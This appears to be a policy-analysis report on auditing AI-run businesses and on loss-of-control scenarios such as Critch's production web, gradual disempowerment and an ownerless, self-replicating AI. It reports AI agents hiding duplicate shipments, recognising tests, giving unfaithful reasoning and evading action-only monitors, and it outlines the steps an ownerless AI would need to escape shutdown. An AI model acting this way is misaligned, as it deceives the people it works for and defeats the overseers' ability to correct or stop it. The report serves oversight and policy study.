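Many audits of AI agents also rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Dayos's reviewer, for example, reads a reasoning chain for each sampled action. IMDA cautions that this reasoning may not faithfully explain the action. It cites Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, mentioned using hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them.

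In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An auditor should therefore take an admission in an agent's written reasoning seriously, such as Grok 4.7 writing that it hides duplicate shipments, but should not clear an agent because its reasoning sounds honest.

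Checking an agent's actions without its reasoning is also incomplete. In tests where the institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute also concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Auditors should keep the reasoning in the log and compare it with records the agent did not write, such as bank statements, delivery receipts and customers' complaints.

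They can also test the agent directly, without relying on its explanations. An auditor of the shop in Lyon could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and count how often the agent shortlists only the younger one. The agent might recognise the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with the vending benchmark, so the applications would have to look real and arrive on ordinary days.

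## A scenario of lasting loss of control: automated firms that trade mainly with each other

An owner, a bank or a court can still stop almost any AI-run business operating in 2026. Some researchers worry about the combined effect of thousands of such firms. In their scenario, people permanently lose the power to direct the economy, even though no AI rebels and each firm does roughly what its owners want. Today's AI-run businesses mostly lose money, so the argument depends on how competition, owners and the law would affect far better ones.

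### The production web

The best-known version of this scenario is the "production web", which AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

The scenario starts with management. Software companies sell AI assistants that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff and even settle quarrels without them. Petersson of Andon Labs expects something similar. Lichtenberg quotes him as doubting that a future chief operating officer will have "that many colleagues".

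Firms that keep their human managers then fall behind, because automated firms close deals faster. Since firms have to match the prices of rivals that use the software, automation spreads even among managers who distrust it.

Next, the automated firms begin to supply one another. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade with factories whose robots can build almost anything, and together they no longer need outside firms. Most of the remaining workers leave with generous retirement packages. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they would have audited. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, also expects agents to trade in currencies designed for them. Clark proposes "translation agents" to explain this trade to people, though people would then have to make sure the translators stayed on their side.

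For a while, goods are cheap and plentiful, and the firms seem to be maximising production. But their real goals lie in model parameters that people can't read, and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts don't help, because competition law depends on showing harm to consumers, and prices are low. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down. The firms go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

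The ending is the most speculative part of the scenario. Critch's claim that the order of events hardly matters is more useful. In one variant, firms automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up. The result is the same because competition drives every variant. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one person away. Similarly, closing one reckless firm would achieve little if a rival took over its customers. Critch wants AI developers to build systems that care about human survival, and people to reduce the competitive pressure.

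### Firms that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why an economy might stop serving people even if nobody wants it to. The economy serves people mostly because it depends on their work and spending, and less because they steer it deliberately by striking, boycotting companies or choosing employers they approve of. A café can sell coffee because its customers earn wages, and they earn wages because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century.

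If AI does most of the work, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Firms also depend less on people's consent. A harmful factory run by agents, for example, doesn't have to find engineers willing to work there. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but decide less and less, and a severe one, in which automated firms outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity hands control to advanced AI in this gradual way and dies out as a result. That estimate is a personal judgement, and there are no data on such an economy to test it against.

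*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to find when people would keep enough influence. In the model, people and an AI that cares nothing for them divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI has made these resources so productive that people need only 20% of them to live as well as they did before AI, and that this share also keeps human workers and institutions going. That leaves 80% for the AI. The AI gains from the deal only if, without human help, it would produce less than 80% of what it could produce with human help and all the resources. Once it could produce more than that alone, trade no longer protects people's standard of living.

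People could still have leverage if they could make the AI lose a lot when relations broke down. In the same example, if the AI needed no human help, people would have to be able to block or destroy more than 20% of its potential output. The power to cut off electricity, servers and payments is leverage of this kind.

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it improves. Most of the model treats all AI systems as a single party with its own goals, whereas the firms in Critch's story compete and start out with human owners. For the production web to form, automated firms have to outcompete other firms, their owners have to be unable or unwilling to slow down, and the law has to fail to correct the loss of human control. Any of these conditions might not be met.

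### Whether automated firms would win

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall well behind those that give AI more control. Software can work all night, and a firm can copy a good agent in minutes, while a good manager takes years to train. The best real-world evidence comes from programming, where engineers at Anthropic now contribute so much AI-written code that they can't be reading it as closely as they did in 2024.

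Outside programming, the evidence is weaker. Unprofitable firms close, and Luna's shop has survived its losses because a research company pays the rent. An agent that bills strangers or deletes a database also costs its owner money, so careful review can pay for itself. But this pressure removes only firms whose faults lose them money, and Medvi's invented doctors brought in customers. If agents improve enough that they seldom make expensive mistakes, competition, which now drives out careless AI-run firms, could start to drive out those that still pay for reviewers.

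AI may also spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in a widely read 2025 essay and restate it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but they argue that these depend on how people put it to use, which takes much longer than improving a model. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what to do with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Better models mainly speed up the first stage. The guide notes that in 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

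Unreliable agents slow adoption further. In newer work described in a Berkman Klein Center notice (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If a firm's agent made 2,000 decisions a day and got 99% of them right, it would still make 20 mistakes a day.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since Reid and colleagues found that companies still kept agents mostly to internal or narrow work. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and Claude now writes most of the code at the company that develops it. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that their essay is popular because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on how fast AI spreads.

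A better reply is that new firms can skip some of the delay. A hospital that adopts AI has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures, which a start-up without staff doesn't have to do. But the start-up's customers, suppliers and regulators still have to adapt, so an online shop would probably automate fully long before a hospital. Slow adoption also doesn't by itself prevent the production web, since Critch's main version unfolds over years. It helps only if people use the extra time to act.

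### Whether owners could slow down

The firms in the production web still have shareholders and boards with the legal right to dismiss an agent, demand dividends or close the company. An obvious objection to the story is that they would use this right long before the farmland ran out.

Owners could probably keep taking profits without slowing their firms' growth much. Suppose one automated firm reinvests everything and grows 100-fold. Over the same period, a rival whose growth rate is 5% lower because it pays dividends would grow about 79-fold and remain a large company. Human review could slow growth far more. If waiting for people to approve deals halved a firm's growth rate, it would grow only tenfold. Owners might therefore go on receiving money from firms they no longer direct, which is the milder of the two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

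Owners may also be unable to stop even if they would all prefer to. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar problem with jobs. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves on wages, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the market loses some sales. With ten equal firms, each loses only a tenth of the sales that its own automation destroys, so all ten automate more than is good for them as a group. The problem gets worse with more competitors. In an example where AI costs 30% of the wage it replaces, firms in a highly competitive market automate at twice the rate they would choose together.

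Human review could suffer in the same way. If honest advertising makes people trust online pharmacies in general, a careful seller pays to check its advertisements and its careless rivals share the benefit. The industry could agree on a minimum standard, although competition law limits such agreements between rivals. Alternatively, a rule could bind all sellers, as the market access rule binds American brokers.

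Customers also have influence, as long as the firms need their money. A boycott could ruin a group of firms that makes 90% of its sales to people, but might do little harm if that share were 10%. Mohseni finds that when AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment with people lasts only while somebody reliably penalises the misaligned variants. Customers can impose such a penalty by leaving, but only if they know about the fault. Medvi's customers, for example, had little reason to boycott it over invented doctors they believed were real.

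Some economists hope that people could live on income from what they own, even if nobody needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy as a warning, because it began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats did stay rich, however. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises a worse possibility, that a sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights. The production web is worrying because it could lead to a lasting loss of control without such open defiance of the law.

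### Whether the law could correct the drift

Regulators can stop an automated firm without understanding it. The firm needs a bank, servers and electricity, and a regulator can order the companies that provide them to cut it off. Banks can also act on their own, as some large US banks did when they turned away outside AI agents. This dependence on other companies is probably the best reason to doubt that the scenario will happen in the near future.

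The power could weaken, though. Firms could move their money into digital currencies or bank in another country. In one of Critch's variants, governments demand detailed reports from the automated firms, but some countries relax their rules to attract them. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules too or lose importance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells this story with laws that require human oversight of major business decisions. Other countries respond by offering tax incentives to attract the companies, because an automated company brings in revenue without needing schools or hospitals.

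In 2026, Argentina's bill for companies without human staff showed how such a contest might start. But the bill met political resistance, and in August the governing party agreed to require a responsible person. The EU has postponed its own oversight requirements.

Resistance like that in Argentina is central to Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and organised refusal. People also react to what they expect, so fear of losing control could cause an upheaval well before AI is able to take control, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička considers a smooth slide into powerlessness unlikely, but does not promise that the upheaval would end well.

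Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI firms also needs its citizens less, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. If that government also pays most people's incomes, they depend on it more. This is plausible for a heavily automated economy, but citizens in 2026 still pay taxes, staff the police and vote.

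*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations for AI agents, also relies mainly on the vote to answer the objection that these corporations would speed up human disempowerment. It argues that AI will become a large part of the economy anyway, and that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate. That is a fair answer if people use this power early. In Critch's variant with automated banks, people ask their governments to shut the firms down, but by then so many people depend on the firms that governments see no way to do it without a civil war.

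Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing income from AI more heavily, but they regard these measures as stopgaps. The more a measure reduces profits, the harder firms will try to get around it, and it works poorly if only some countries adopt it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

### An AI with no owner

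A different worry is an AI that copies itself to rented servers, pays for them with its own earnings and is under nobody's control. In the production web, firms still have owners, but competition among many firms causes those owners to lose their influence. An ownerless AI could arise from a single escape or from neglect. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that most autonomous tools stop when they finish a task, but people can also direct a machine to carry on for as long as it is able. Such a machine might continue to trade if its owner died.

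To support itself, an ownerless AI would have to earn more than its servers cost, get past identity checks, and avoid being shut down. It would also need a copy of its own model. An agent like Tally, which uses a developer's model over the internet, doesn't have one, so the developer could cut it off. This protection doesn't apply to models that anyone can download.

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests covered simplified early steps, such as passing a financial firm's identity checks and buying computing power. The institute thought models could not yet carry out the whole sequence undetected in the real world. Models have improved considerably in the year since, so these results are better evidence of a rapid trend than of what models can do now. Earning enough to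 keep running may be harder, since agents given real money and a head start have mostly lost the money.

Tighter identity checks and secure storage of models would make an ownerless AI less likely, but they would not help with a network of properly registered firms whose owners had stopped directing them.

### Signs to watch

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. The table adds signs that more closely match the stages of the production web.

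| Sign | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Trade between automated firms | A growing share of their output never reaches a human buyer | Their supply chains still end with people |
| Profits reinvested without human approval | Agents choose most new investments | Owners approve them or take the money out |
| Market share of firms that keep human review | They lose customers to firms that dropped it | They hold their own, or customers prefer them |
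| Dependence on human work | Automated firms can repair and expand their own power plants and chip factories | They stop within weeks if people stop working |
| Time needed to halt a firm | Months, or no safe way to do it | Hours, with other suppliers ready to take over |

Trade between automated firms is still tiny. In an early example, one of ClawBank's incorporated agents bought a logo from another in June 2026. Payment systems could help count such deals, because Google's protocol already includes a signal to the card network that an agent made the purchase. But the raw total would be misleading, because ordinary firms also sell a great deal to one another. A steel mill that sells nothing directly to consumers still depends on people who buy cars. Statisticians would have to trace goods to the end of the supply chain and measure how much stays among automated firms.

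Reinvestment is easier to check within a single firm. An auditor could ask who approved each of the firm's largest investments that year, and whether that person had rejected any others. If an agent proposed 200 investments and the board approved all 200 in one afternoon, the auditor should count them as unapproved. It would also be a warning sign if the owners could no longer explain what the firm was building, even if it served its customers well.

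Regulators could hold drills to measure how quickly they can stop a firm. They would choose a willing company, order its bank and hosting provider to suspend it, and time how long its last agent took to stop trading. Existing procedures can be slow. The FDA, for example, took weeks just to write to Medvi. A drill should also test what happens to customers. If a town gets its electricity from an automated company, regulators can't really halt the company until another supplier can provide the power.
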